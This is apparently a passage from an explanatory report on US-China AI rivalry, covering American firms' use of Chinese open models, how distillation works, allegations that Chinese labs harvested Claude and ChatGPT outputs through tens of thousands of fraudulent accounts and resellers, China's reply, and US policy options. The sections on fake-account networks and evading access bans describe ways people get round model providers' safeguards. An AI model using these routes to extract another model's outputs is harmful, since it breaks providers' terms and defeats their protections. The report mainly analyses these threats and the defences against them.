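The risk to customers' data depends on where the model runs. A company that sends requests to a server in China gives the data in them to the server's owner. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, where Alibaba has no obvious way to see the conversations. Hidden flaws in the model are a more serious concern for a company like Airbnb, particularly if it lets the model write software or take actions without a person checking.

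The chairmen also worry about hackers. They cite an attacker who breached South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is a reason to worry about the release of powerful open models, but not much of a reason for Airbnb to stop using Qwen, because hackers could still download the models even if every American company stopped using them.

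The report's 12 recommendations include funding American open-weight models, requiring suppliers to disclose which models their products contain, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and the most sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, who thinks the main problem is that the United States isn't competing seriously in cheap open models. The evidence from the three companies supports this view, since they adopted Chinese models for their price and quality. A good American alternative would probably win back many such companies without a ban.

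### How distillation works

Customers who buy access to a model can collect its answers and use them to train another model. In this process, called distillation, a weaker "student" model learns to give answers similar to those of a strong "teacher" model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

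AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one case from a 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to train a version of Qwen with 72 billion parameters.

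The student model can learn how to set out a proof, when to check its work, or how to divide a programming job into steps. It doesn't receive the teacher's parameters, and its developer doesn't learn how the teacher was built. The student must already have a good deal of ability, which comes from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it.

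Distillation is cheap partly because a strong model finds good answers more quickly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to solve a problem before it can learn from the solution. If it succeeds with probability p and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the average cost of one correct solution is

tokens per solution = 10,000 / p

A weak model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs a million tokens to produce one correct solution, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs 20,000, or one-fiftieth as many. The developer can then reuse the solution in any number of training runs.

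The larger saving is in research. The teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments that showed how to produce such a model, including the ones that failed. A competitor can copy some of the results without learning the method, but it may then not know how to improve on the teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

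Companies also sell some knowledge. The House chairmen cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling companies, which hire people to write and grade training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. If that figure is right, Chinese laboratories spend more on American data labelling each year than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research and development compute in a year.

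### What American companies allege

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still copying from ChatGPT a year after its first major release, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

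In September Anthropic made a much larger allegation, attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' conversations to Claude and training on its replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, so this could have exposed customers who thought they were using a Chinese model.

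For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table uses an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, chosen only for illustration.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | Tokens | Compared with V3's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

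Even the largest total is far too small to replace pretraining, but it would be huge for the later stages of training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fine-tuning stage with only about 800,000 examples. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would cost about $4.5 million, which is very little for a company of its size.

Anthropic based the February accusations on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported its general claim in September when they accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work.

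Some details in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. This doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every line of the advisory.

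### China's reply

Like the foreign ministry, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. It described distillation as a common way for AI models to learn from one another. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of double standards because some American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

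The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and it isn't illegal in itself. But while DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows it, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The stronger part of the American complaint is about broken contracts and fake accounts.

Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, American officials warned that some of the copying could be intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials were open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitments, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne.

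### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The same American official said the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation doesn't explain everything. Chinese companies pretrain their own models, and outsiders can examine their designs and confirm that methods such as DeepSeek's memory compression work. Copying Claude's answers wouldn't have taught DeepSeek how to save memory. Distillation is much more likely to have helped with coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic claimed in its February report that the three companies targeted these skills.

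The formula for the lag in the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that distillation doubles or triples what Chinese companies get from their compute, which roughly fits Epoch AI's guess about its effect. Losing it would then add

ln 2 / ln (2.5 × 10) ≈ 0.22 years, or about three months

if it only doubles the value of their compute and algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and

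ln 3 / ln (2.5 × 3) ≈ 0.55 years, or between six and seven months

if it triples the value and efficiency grows threefold. A seven-month lag would become a lag of roughly 10 to 14 months. That would be a serious setback, but China would still be far ahead of every country except the United States.

New defences against distillation may soon provide a better test. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. In November, one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed such defences for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the gap through 2027. The new rule on overseas data centres took effect only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so if Chinese models fall further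 behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### Can models be controlled like chips?

Some American AI companies restrict Chinese access to their models as a matter of company policy. American export law doesn't generally require a licence to let a foreign customer query a model. OpenAI cut off developers in China from its programming interface in 2024. Anthropic, citing national security, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its ban resembles the government's headquarters rule for chips, which also covers foreign subsidiaries.

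These bans are harder to enforce than chip controls because a distiller needs only accounts, while a chip smuggler has to buy expensive servers and move them across a border. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to American models, and Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Someone who has collected a model's answers can also copy them without limit. Cutting the data collected by 95% may therefore reduce its value by much less than 95%, if the remaining examples are good and developers share them.

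AI companies have a stronger incentive than chipmakers to police their customers. Nvidia earns money from a chip even if a buyer later smuggles it to China, but a distiller uses Anthropic's answers to build a competing product. Anthropic has limited suspicious customers' use, banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it harder to extract a model's reasoning, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. It accepts that these measures cost revenue and can disrupt honest customers. It also wants other companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers will otherwise move to whichever good model is least protected.

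The surest way to stop distillation is not to sell access to a model. A company could use its best model only for its own research, but it would give up the income that helps pay for the next one.

The US government has so far left most of this to the companies. The agencies' September advisory recommends that companies detect suspicious use, make their models' answers less useful to suspected distillers and share information with each other. As of mid-October, the government hadn't put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, though Z.ai was already on it for other reasons.

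Congress has focused on Chinese models that Americans use. Private companies may use them freely, though some government departments have banned them, according to Slashdot. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would ban ten Chinese companies' models at the Pentagon. A milder third bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

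A ban on government purchases is feasible because agencies can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks it. A general ban would be much harder to enforce, since people have already downloaded the models and can share copies. Even the Senate's narrower ban would sometimes be difficult to apply, because it also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones, including through distillation. If an American company trained a model on a million answers, 50,000 of them from Qwen, the Pentagon would have to decide whether the model was substantially derived from Qwen. It would usually have to rely on the company to disclose that it had used Qwen's answers.
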